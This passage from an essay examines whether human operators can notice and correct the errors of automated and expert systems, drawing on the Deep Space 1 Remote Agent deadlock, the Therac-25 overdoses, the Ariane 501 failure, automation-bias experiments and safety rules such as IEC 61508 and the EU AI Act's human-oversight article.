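On Friday 21 May, a second real fault occurred during the shorter run. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost between the probe's ordinary software and Remote Agent, so Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the run met its remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues never established why the message was lost. They had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending the readings at intervals would have protected it, but they had considered this outside the scope of the experiment.

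### The same error, two years earlier

Havelund and colleagues, a separate group at NASA's Ames Research Center, had found the same kind of fault in 1997. They used a model checker, a program that checks every order in which a system's processes could take their steps, whereas an ordinary test tries only the order that happens to occur. They first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of the executive's Lisp code to a 500-line model, which took about 12 person-weeks. A typical analysis then took 20 seconds or less.

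It led them to five errors, four of which arose when processes interrupted one another at the wrong moment. Remote Agent's programmers thought testing would probably have missed them. One error was in a process that watched for changes on the spacecraft. The process went to sleep if it found no new events, but it could miss an event that arrived between the check and the sleep. The group recommended closing that gap.

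The deadlock came from the same mistake in another part of the executive, which the programmers wrote after the 1997 analysis. Nobody ran the model checker on the new code. The group had set out to evaluate the technique and had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole program.

After the failure, the Remote Agent team gave the group the executive's code and challenged them to find the fault without being told where it was. On Friday, some of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who were not told what looked wrong, built a model of those lines, and by Sunday the checker had produced the deadlock. The exercise was not entirely blind, because the group knew that the failure involved two processes signalling to each other, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. It is good evidence that a checker can quickly confirm a suspicion,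 but weaker evidence that it would have found the fault in the full program without human guidance.

Seeing inside Remote Agent let engineers find within a day a fault that thousands of ground runs had missed. Correcting the system's beliefs would not have helped, and the best chance of preventing the deadlock was before launch.

### How the Therac-25 punished a quick correction

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a strong electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into position. For electron treatment, the turntable moved the target away, and the beam had to be about a hundred times weaker. If the strong beam fired without the target in its path, it would burn the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on its software.

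Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct what happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator had prescription details to enter for an electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, noticed, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e" and returned quickly to the bottom of the screen. The software handled this as follows:

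1. When the cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated the prescription as complete and began to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. The operator made her correction within those eight seconds.
3. The routine that controlled the turntable used the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
4. The routine that set up the beam did not detect the correction and left the beam at X-ray strength.

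The screen showed the right prescription. The program would have detected the correction if the operator had finished it after the magnets were set, so the fault appeared only when an operator had become practised enough to type quickly.

When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine listed this only as a "dose input 2" error. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), later testified that it meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had asked for, so she reasonably concluded that the patient had received too little. In fact the beam was so intense that it had overwhelmed the instruments measuring it. She pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

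The machine could stop in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete restart, but after a "treatment pause" the operator could continue by pressing one key, P, up to five times. Operators often did this. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and most error messages did not concern safety. At Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator whose display showed that no dose had been delivered kept pressing P until the fifth pause locked the machine.

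On 11 April 1986 the same operator in Tyler saw Malfunction 54 again while treating another patient, who died three weeks later. This time she remembered what she had typed. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked at the console until they could produce the message at will, and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type quickly.

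As a first remedy, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts beneath it. This kept operators from triggering the fault but left it in the software. In January 1987 a different software error led to another fatal overdose, at Yakima, Washington. A counter that could only hold numbers up to 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped its check of the turntable when the counter was at zero.

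Operators of the Therac-25 could stop it, restart it and change a prescription, but they could not see that the turntable and beam settings did not match. The machine only partly diagnosed its own fault. It detected a problem with the dose but did not locate the cause, and it displayed a figure that indicated an underdose when the patient had received an overdose. The operator overrode a correct warning when she pressed P to proceed.

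Michie and Johnston's requirement would have helped her at that moment. A message that the turntable was set for electrons and the beam for X-rays would have given her a strong reason not to continue. It would also have given AECL a better lead after the Hamilton accident, which the company blamed on a faulty switch without ever showing that the switch was the cause. But it would have come too late to prevent the first overdose in Tyler, which took less than a second. Preventing that overdose required something like the Therac-20's hardware, which could block the beam regardless of the software's output.

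### Two Ariane units with the same error

Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance units, which measured the rocket's movement and reported it to the main computer. One was in use and the other was a spare. On 4 June 1996, on the rocket's first flight, both shut down about 37 seconds after the flight sequence began. The official Inquiry Board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, set out the chain of events in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996):

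1. Both units were still running a routine that helped to align them before launch. Engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, and it served no purpose once Ariane 5 had left the ground.
2. The routine tried to store a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a space that could hold no number above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value was too large.
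3. The spare unit detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. Less than a tenth of a second later, the unit in use did the same.
4. The unit in use sent the main computer a pattern of diagnostic data. The computer read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air began to tear it apart, and it destroyed itself as designed.

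The units had detected a real error immediately and saved the details in a memory that investigators recovered from the wreckage, which helped the Board identify the cause. Self-diagnosis located the fault better here than on Deep Space 1 or the Therac-25, but the response to the diagnosis destroyed the rocket.

The designers had assumed that an error of this kind would come from a random hardware failure. Shutting down is the right response to such a failure, because the spare is unlikely to fail at the same time. But both units ran the same software on the same data, so a software error would affect both. The Board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate. The routine that failed was not needed, and a unit that ignored the error could have gone on guiding the rocket.

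A rule that operators must be able to understand and refute a system would have made no difference during the flight. Nobody was on board, and the staff on the ground could destroy the rocket but not steer it. The rocket began to break up about two seconds after it lost guidance, which is too little time to read an explanation, let alone dispute it.

The same demand might have done some good if it had served the engineers who reused the software. The original programmers had identified seven values that could grow too large. To save processing time, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true of Ariane 4. The Board found no justification for the decision in the code, and thought that the mass of other documents had effectively hidden the reasoning from reviewers. Dependency records like those Stallman and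 Sussman's program kept would have tied the missing protection to an assumption about horizontal speed. Anyone preparing the software for a faster rocket could then have checked that assumption against the planned trajectory.

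## Whether people notice and correct a machine's errors

The power to correct a system is useful only if the operator notices that something is wrong, finds the fault and fixes it in time. The operator must also leave sound decisions alone, because changing one adds an error that the machine did not make.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 of them wrong. Its operator notices 12 of the errors, locates the fault in eight of those and corrects seven. He also turns one in every 100 correct decisions into an error, which adds about ten. Together they make 23 errors, three more than the machine would have made alone. To break even, he could spoil no more than seven of the 980 correct decisions. A more reliable machine makes this harder, since it leaves him fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. This calculation treats all errors as equal, though, and catching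 one false missile warning could matter more than many smaller mistakes.

### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial plant can add to the problems of its human operators. In Bainbridge's account, a designer who thinks people are unreliable tries to remove them by automating as much as possible. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

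Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that operators lose under automation. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new level of output with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct himself. After years of only watching, the expert may handle the plant like a novice, and then he cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy control. He also forgets how the plant behaves. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

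An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for how the plant was behaving. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time to prepare this way.

Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers may make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without thinking about them.

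Even an alert operator cannot check every step of a computer that works faster and weighs more factors than he does. He can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, he has no reliable standard for judging those decisions, and Bainbridge called his task impossible.

One of her recommendations, published a year before Michie and Johnston's book, closely resembles theirs. If an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, she wrote, the computer has to make them using methods and at a speed that he can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, when he disagrees with a decision, he cannot trace the reasoning back to see where he starts to disagree. But being able to trace decisions does not keep him in practice, and he will trace one only if he already doubts it.

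Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for part of each shift, or by practising on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most operator training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her criticism to the specialists who try to fit work to people. They argue that these specialists' reliance on training, procedures and design can also increase the problems it is meant to reduce.

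### Missed events and wrong prompts

An operator who has seen a machine be right hundreds of times has some reason to stop checking it, especially if he has other work to do. A machine that often fails keeps him alert. The risk of missing an error is therefore greatest when the machine is nearly always right but still needs checking. In a 2010 review of the research, Parasuraman and Manzey found this over-reliance in experts as well as novices, and found that training did little to prevent it.

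*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight runs of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They also had to respond to 100 events, for example by pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone.

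Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that it could be wrong and that their instruments were always right. The aid missed six events and gave six prompts that the instruments contradicted.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No prompts |
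| Correct responses, out of the 88 occasions when the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

In the 1999 article, students with the aid did better over all 100 events, and those without it did better only when the aid failed. The abstract, however, states that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity should cause alarm about cockpit design.

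With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. The aid was therefore useful overall if all mistakes mattered equally, but it would have done more harm than good if mistakes on the 12 occasions when it failed were twice as harmful as the others.

These students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced events correctly 81 per cent of the time, while the true figure was 94 per cent. Most of them still followed wrong prompts that they could have caught by checking the gauges or map. Those who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

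In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether warnings or working in pairs would reduce these errors. They had 144 students do the task, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. They told some that they could check the aid's prompts, told others that they must, and taught a third group about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Teaching people about the errors reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Pairs did no better than individuals.

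An operator can check a wrong prompt, but he has nothing to check when the machine misses an event. Similarly, MYCIN gives a doctor no cue to ask about a disease it never considered.

Professionals make similar mistakes to students. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, describe a 2017 experiment on managing road traffic. Participants chose how to control the flow at a slip road, gave their reason and recorded how they read a chart of the traffic. They then compared their answers with a computer's and could change their own. They often treated the computer's answer as something to confirm, and commonly overlooked that it had the wrong slip road or had misread the chart. Baber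 and colleagues consider this a particular problem when a computer is right more than 80 per cent of the time, because users then need to examine its answers more closely than if it were poor or perfect. The paper gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### Seeing how a model reached its answer

The participants in these studies were not shown the machine's reasoning, so the results don't directly refute Michie and Johnston. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which about 3,800 members of the American public, recruited online, estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Some of them could see the model's reasoning.

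Some participants had a model that used eight facts about each flat. Others had a simpler model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the price. The flats and the model's prices were the same for everyone, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers had presented the model.

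In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced ten ordinary flats and then two odd ones, one of which had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, without adjusting for the flat having only one bedroom.

People who could see how the simpler model worked were best at predicting its prices, so they did understand it better. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats, where following it would have helped. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see how a model worked stayed closer to its inflated price than people who saw only the price. The second experiment produced the same result with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to the level of an average American home.

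The third experiment changed the order by having its 1,000 participants price every flat themselves before they learned that there was a model. This time, seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to how well they corrected the price of either odd flat.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures on the screen had distracted people from the flat, much as the alarms at Three Mile Island had overwhelmed the operators. In the fourth experiment, they showed half of 800 people a red message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings once again did worse than those who did not. With it, both groups moved further from the model's price, and the difference between them essentially disappeared.

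The researchers measured how well people corrected a mistake by how far their final prices differed from the model's. That measure cannot fully separate failing to notice the mistake from noticing it and trusting the model anyway, though the effect of the message suggests that many people had failed to notice. The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, so they lost no money when they were wrong. An estate agent might have spotted the third bathroom at once. Participants could overrule the model's price but could not reduce the value it put on a bathroom, so the experiments did not test whether people can correct a system's reasoning.

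### Locating and correcting the fault

People do much better when they already know a result is wrong and have a tool for tracing its cause. Ko began the Carnegie Mellon doctoral thesis *Asking and Answering Questions about the Causes of Software Behavior* by watching programmers debug. They started with a question, such as why a button had done nothing, then guessed at the cause and searched the code to check. Only 10 to 20 per cent of their attempts produced a valid explanation.

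Ko built a tool called the Whyline, which lets users ask why something did or did not happen in a program they have just run. In one example, a user is making a game like Pac-Man, and the character fails to change size. She selects the question "Why didn't Pac resize?" The tool searches a record of the run and shows her that the instruction to resize never ran, because the program had already marked the character as eaten. If she wrongly assumes that an instruction did not run and asks why, the tool shows her that it did.

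Ko made versions for a teaching language, the programming language Java and a word processor. In controlled experiments, people using them finished debugging tasks between 20 and 800 per cent faster and succeeded between 20 and 200 per cent more often. This is good evidence that being able to question a program helps people locate faults. But each task began with something visibly wrong, so the experiments do not show that people would notice faults unprompted.

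*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program whose reasoning ordinary users can change. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders, such as hockey and baseball. It learns how common each word is in each folder from the messages already there, and multiplies the odds for each folder accordingly, much as the Edinburgh oil-platform system did with its observations.

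Suppose the two folders are the same size, so the odds start even. A new message contains "Stanley", which is six times as common in the hockey folder because of the Stanley Cup, and "tiger", which is twice as common in the baseball folder. The program multiplies the odds on hockey by six and then halves them, which gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent.

EluciDebug shows the user these words, sized by their influence. She sees that the message is about a baseball player called Stanley, and reduces the importance of that word until it has no effect. The odds on hockey fall to 1 to 2, so the message goes to the baseball folder. But her change is a rule correction, so the classifier also loses one of its best clues for later messages about the Stanley Cup.

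Kulesza and colleagues report that this approach increased people's understanding of the program by 52 per cent. It also let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning program, who could correct it only by giving it more examples. Explanation helped people make better corrections here, but anyone who follows sport can see at a glance whether a message is about hockey or baseball. A doctor who consults a program because he is unsure of the diagnosis can't tell so easily whether the program is wrong.

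### Making a sound decision worse

In the flat-price experiments, participants who had the model's help priced ordinary flats, where its answers needed no correction, more accurately than people who had no model. But they were less accurate than the model itself, so on average they would have done better to accept its price. For one odd flat, the researchers had a real sale price. Participants adjusted the model's answer and came closer to that price than the model did, but people who had never seen the model came closer still.

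Checking a computer's output can do harm even when the operator changes nothing. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

Kulesza and colleagues acknowledge that users may make a learning program's predictions worse, and they recommend making every correction easy to reverse. This works well for sorting email, and the householder with the heating controller could also undo a bad rule as soon as the house went cold. But an operator cannot take back a dose of radiation, so restoring the old rule would protect only later patients.

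### The effect of time pressure

Bainbridge thought that people could solve problems impressively when they had time, but were less effective under time pressure. In her view, if a plant can safely run on for several minutes after a failure, operators may be able to work out what is wrong. For faster failures, they may need to have practised a response so thoroughly that it gives them time to think. If a failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no automatic response can be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that the plant should not be built.

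Lack of time affects some stages more than others. An operator who is already watching can notice a problem quickly. In Skitka's experiment, students had ten seconds to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone, before it returned to a safe value. Students without the aid missed almost none of these events. Those with the aid had just as long to respond but missed four in ten of the events it failed to announce, more from lack of attention than lack of time.

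The ability to locate a fault suffers more, because an operator who has not been controlling the plant needs time to work out its state, and every question he puts to a program uses some of that time. A tool like the Whyline could save him minutes, though Ko tested it on debugging tasks, not in plant emergencies.

A hurried operator is likely to skip the checks that would show whether his correction of the fault works, such as testing it on Shortliffe's stored cases.

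Pressure may also lead people to overrule sound decisions. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko, which found that people sharing work with a computer let it make most of the assignments when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, by contrast, found that busy operators tend to neglect the automated part of their work. Busy operators can do both, checking the machine less and overruling it more.

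### Whether poor explanations are to blame

Someone who shares Michie's view could reply that these experiments tested poor explanations rather than the principle. A price per bathroom in a formula doesn't explain why a bathroom should be worth so much in a one-bedroom flat. Michie and Johnston had warned that showing the steps of a program designed without regard for its readers would not make it understandable. An estate agent explaining the same price would begin with the odd layout. The message in red did roughly that, and people's estimates improved.

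The participants also had no way to argue with the model. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on algorithms in professions such as medicine and law, argues that transparency and explanation are too weak as goals, and that designers should build systems professionals can challenge while they work. Baber and colleagues similarly want explanation to be a two-way exchange, where the user can dispute which facts matter or ask what would change without one of them. They argue that few current AI systems support this. EluciDebug, which had encouraging results, came closer than the other systems here because its users could respond to an explanation by changing it.

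This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it doesn't fully explain the results with the simpler model. That model applied easy arithmetic to two facts about a flat, which put it well within Michie's human window. People who saw its workings understood it well enough to predict its answers better than anyone else, but they still overlooked what was odd about the flat.

The experiments are consistent with Michie and Johnston's earlier claim that people can step in usefully only if they understand a system. But they count against the stronger claim that people who understand a system will step in when they should. A certificate based on understanding, or a law that relies on human oversight, depends on that stronger claim.

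The reply also needs a limit, because if every explanation that fails counts as a poor one, no experiment could count against the principle. A fair test would set the standard for a good explanation in advance, as Kulesza and colleagues tried to do with their list of principles. It would give trained operators the same system with and without such explanations, and let both groups correct its reasoning under a realistic time limit. It would hide a few errors among many sound decisions, and count both the decisions that operators corrected and those they made worse. None of the experiments described here did all of this.

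In the flat-price studies, transparency helped the researchers find the model's errors, though it did not help the participants do so. To find flats that the model would misprice, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read its formula, saw how much it added for each bathroom, and looked for a flat with too many. They point out that this would have been harder with a model whose workings they could not see. The researchers were looking for a fault, had as much time as they liked, and could choose the case that would expose it.

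## What safety standards and regulators require

When an authority certifies a system, it approves a particular version on evidence about that version. Builders usually present the evidence in a safety case, a collection of documents arguing that the design is acceptably safe. Gurr (1997), in *Knowledge engineering in the communication of information for safety critical systems*, draws on a study by MacKenzie to separate the arguments that these documents contain:

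- Construction: the builders followed a process that leads to safe systems.
- Induction: the system has passed tests.
- Deduction: a mathematical proof shows that the design does what its specification requires.

A rule correction weakens all of these arguments. An operator who adds a new rule has not followed the builders' process, nobody has tested the resulting version, and any proof applied only to the old rules.

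### How a new rule can spoil a tested case

Suppose a program at a gas plant has two rules. If the relief valve's indicator is on, the program concludes that the valve has lifted. If the program concludes that the valve has lifted, it cuts off the gas supply. An authority approves the program after running it on three stored cases in which engineers know what the valve really did.

One night the indicator comes on and the program advises cutting off the supply. The operator hears no escaping gas and correctly suspects that the lamp is faulty. He changes the first rule so that the program concludes the valve has lifted only if the indicator is on and someone can hear gas.

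| Case | Indicator | Noise | What the valve did | Approved version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored case A | On | Yes | Lifted | Cut off supply | Cut off supply |
| Stored case B | Off | No | Stayed shut | Keep running | Keep running |
| Stored case C | On | No | Lifted, but a compressor drowned the noise | Cut off supply | Keep running (wrong) |
| Tonight | On | No | Stayed shut; the lamp was faulty | Cut off supply (wrong) | Keep running |

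The new rule gives the right advice tonight but the wrong advice in case C, which the approved version had passed. Better wording would not have helped, because the program has the same two facts both times, and any rule that uses only those facts must give the same advice.

A case correction avoids the problem because it leaves the rules unchanged. When the operator marks tonight's indicator as faulty, all three stored cases give the same results as before. The authority still has to check that the program responds properly when someone withdraws a fact, and the operator may withdraw the wrong one. But engineers can test the withdrawal function before the system goes into service, which they cannot do for a rule written later.

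Replacing the evidence that software is reliable can take years. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics, and its Part 7 describes techniques. An early edition of Part 7 (IEC, 2000) sets out how much trouble-free use can justify trusting a piece of software, though such a record is sufficient by itself only in rare cases. If software fails on average once in every 100 demands, its chance of getting through *n* demands without a failure is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 5 per cent for 300 demands. So 300 demands without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no worse than one in 100. Showing a rate no worse than one in 100,000 with 99.9 per cent confidence takes 690,000 demands without a failure.

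The count applies only to an identified version with an unchanged specification. A single plant that called on the software once a week would need almost six years to reach 300, and a new rule could reset the count to zero.

### The 1989 report and the demand for supervision

In 1989 the Council for Science and Society, a British body, published *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*, the report of a group that Margaret Boden chaired. Tebbutt outlines it in *Will we let expert systems into our lives?* (1988), a magazine review whose date is his own guess. The report describes five ways expert systems can fail. It proposes a code of practice for the people who build them, and legislation to ensure that nobody is misled about the nature of an expert system offered to the public.

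One of the report's examples was a system for managing a battle. According to the report, nobody could test such a system in a realistic setting, so nobody could know whether it worked until it was too late. This is a harder problem for a certifier than changing rules, because even the first version would lack adequate evidence that it works.

*Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990) cites the report for calls to restrict unsupervised or autonomous systems in safety-critical situations. British television had aired such concerns by then. Fox described a fear of catastrophic errors and a worse fear of catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish.

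Fox's own proposals went beyond supervision. He wanted people to be able to find the reasons for any decision that led to an error, and a skilled supervisor to have overriding control where practical. He also wanted supervisors and auditors to be able to examine the options a program had considered and its data, assumptions, conclusions and goals, and potentially to intervene in any aspect of the decision. Read literally, this last demand includes both case corrections and rule corrections. However, he did not explain how an operator would make such a correction or who would check it, and the only intervention he spelled out was overriding control.

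People supervising a computer can also reject good advice. Tebbutt's example was the storm that struck Britain in 1987. He wrote that computers had predicted it, but people had not believed the prediction, and the country was unprepared.

### How IEC 61508 rates artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, SIL 1 means it fails on fewer than one demand in ten on average, and SIL 4 on fewer than one in 10,000. In a typical function described in a presentation by the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024), sensors measure the pressure in a vessel, a programmable controller applies an if-then rule, and a valve shuts. Engineers analyse the hazards to work out the level each function needs.

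The higher the level, the more the standard expects of the software. In a 1997 draft of Part 3, IEC (1997) rated techniques for designing and changing software as follows:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence fault correction | No advice either way | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No advice either way | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
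| Safety bag (an independent monitor) | No advice either way | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Retesting the complete system after a change | No advice either way | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

The 2010 edition kept the low rating for artificial intelligence, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an Analog Devices safety engineer. A rating of "not recommended" strongly discourages a technique but does not ban it. Engineers who use it have to justify it in their safety plan and persuade the assessor.

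Artificial intelligence fault correction is close to the self-diagnosis that some builders of expert systems had in mind. As the IEC describes it, the technique includes forecasting faults from trends, correcting them and supervising the system, using process models and safety analysis done while the system runs. Part 7 is surprisingly favourable, suggesting that such systems could work very efficiently because engineers might derive their rules directly from the specification and check them against it.

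The same entry gives no direct reason for the poor rating in Part 3. It only refers readers to a warning about error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so that a computer can repair damage to it. The simplest such code repeats every digit three times:

1. The sender wants to send 0, so it sends 000.
2. If interference changes one digit, the receiver gets 010. The majority are 0s, so it correctly restores the 0.
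3. If interference changes two digits, the receiver gets 110. The majority are now 1s, so it "corrects" the message to 1.

After step 3, the receiver has a wrong message and no sign of the error. A code can properly correct only a predetermined fraction of errors, so the IEC advises that safety-related systems should normally discard faulty data instead of repairing it.

The analogy between a code and a program that repairs its own faults is reasonable, but it overstates the program's reliability in one respect. The designer of a code knows exactly how many wrong digits it can handle, while the designer of a diagnostic program can list only the faults they thought of. Discarding data is safe only if the system has something to fall back on, and Ariane 5 had nothing once both its guidance units had shut down.

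Dynamic reconfiguration keeps a system working by moving its tasks from a failed part to the remaining parts. IEC discusses mainly failed hardware but extends the idea to software with enough redundancy. Remote Agent did something similar when it chose a way of steering that avoided a thruster valve it had diagnosed as stuck. Part 7 includes an instruction to consider this technique from the start of the design and no warning against it.

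### A narrow entry with a wide effect

The table rates artificial intelligence only as a means of correcting faults, but engineers read it as a warning about the whole field. Gurr concluded from a 1995 draft that knowledge-based systems were highly unlikely to be acceptable in the critical parts of safety-critical systems, but still saw a role for them in organising safety cases and presenting those cases to readers from different professions. An Analog Devices blog post also applies the rating to artificial intelligence in general, citing excessive complexity and behaviour that engineers cannot fully predict.

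Practitioners gave similar advice. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, collects what members of a mailing list on safety-critical systems suggested in 2000 to anyone whose customer wanted artificial intelligence:

1. Redesign the system without it.
2. If the customer refuses, isolate it or interlock it with conventional components that keep it from doing harm.
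3. If that is impossible, withdraw from the project and cite a professional code of practice.

One member, Ken Frith, had started the discussion by asking how anyone could provide satisfactory assurance for a system that changes itself as it learns. Another, Peter Ladkin, replied that nobody had a method that even approached verification in the usual sense. Harper thought part of the difficulty lay in the methods, which can show that a program matches its specification but not that the specification describes safe behaviour in the world.

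Frith's question applies equally to a system that an operator changes. IEC 61508 covers such changes in its modification requirements, which apply whether or not the software uses artificial intelligence. The 1997 IEC draft highly recommends analysing the effects of any change and retesting the altered part at every safety integrity level (SIL). It recommends retesting other affected parts at SIL 1 and highly recommends it at higher levels. An operator in an emergency might manage a rough analysis, but could hardly retest a complete SIL 3 system.

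### The next edition and the guidance on AI

In April 2026 IEC's catalogue still listed the 2010 edition of Part 7, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety that IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2024, notes that the entries for the two discouraged techniques are under review for future editions of Part 3. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report without changes.

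TR 5469 offers guidance and imposes no duties. Its introduction describes the fixed-version problem in machine learning. If a model keeps improving itself, its behaviour moves away from what engineers rigorously tested, which undermines the evidence for its safety. An individual robot that adjusts its own model as it learns is an example of dynamic reconfiguration, which TR 5469 contrasts with regular updates that go through a managed process.

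To allow for change, the report also suggests that developers list every foreseeable event that might require one, such as an anomaly in service or ageing of the original requirements, and write a "model change protocol" that defines what to do in each case. Engineers still analyse and retest the changed system, but they settle the procedure during development.

Other guidance focuses on lower-risk uses of AI. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue summary of a draft amendment to the railway software standard, emphasises using AI in software that is not critical to safety and as an aid to development. Examples include choosing which tests to run first and drafting documents.

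### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places extra requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk, including some that sort job applicants or help keep electricity supplies safe. Its definition of AI includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, so it can cover expert systems as well as neural networks.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

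- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

On the scale of five operator powers, Article 14 clearly includes stopping the system and overruling its output. It only partly includes seeing the reasoning, because a person with good information about the system's error rates can interpret an output correctly without following any of the steps that produced it. The duty to remain aware of over-reliance is sensible, although in Skitka's experiment, teaching students about over-reliance reduced only one of their two kinds of error.

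The heating controller example shows a gap in Article 14, though no regulator would call that controller high-risk. The controller would mostly meet the article's requirements if it had an off switch, a manual override and a clear account of how often it wrongly decides that the house is empty. The householder still might have no way to enter the fact that somebody is ill upstairs. A lawyer could argue that the power to "intervene" includes entering that fact, but the article doesn't expressly require it.

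Other parts of the Act discourage rule corrections. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An organisation that makes such a change to somebody else's system takes on the provider's duties, so a hospital could become responsible for a system because one of its doctors rewrote a rule. The Act makes an exception for a system that continues to learn in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

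None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review reported that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026.

### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change normally requires another review. In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to have some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance of December 2024 on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan have three parts:

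1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
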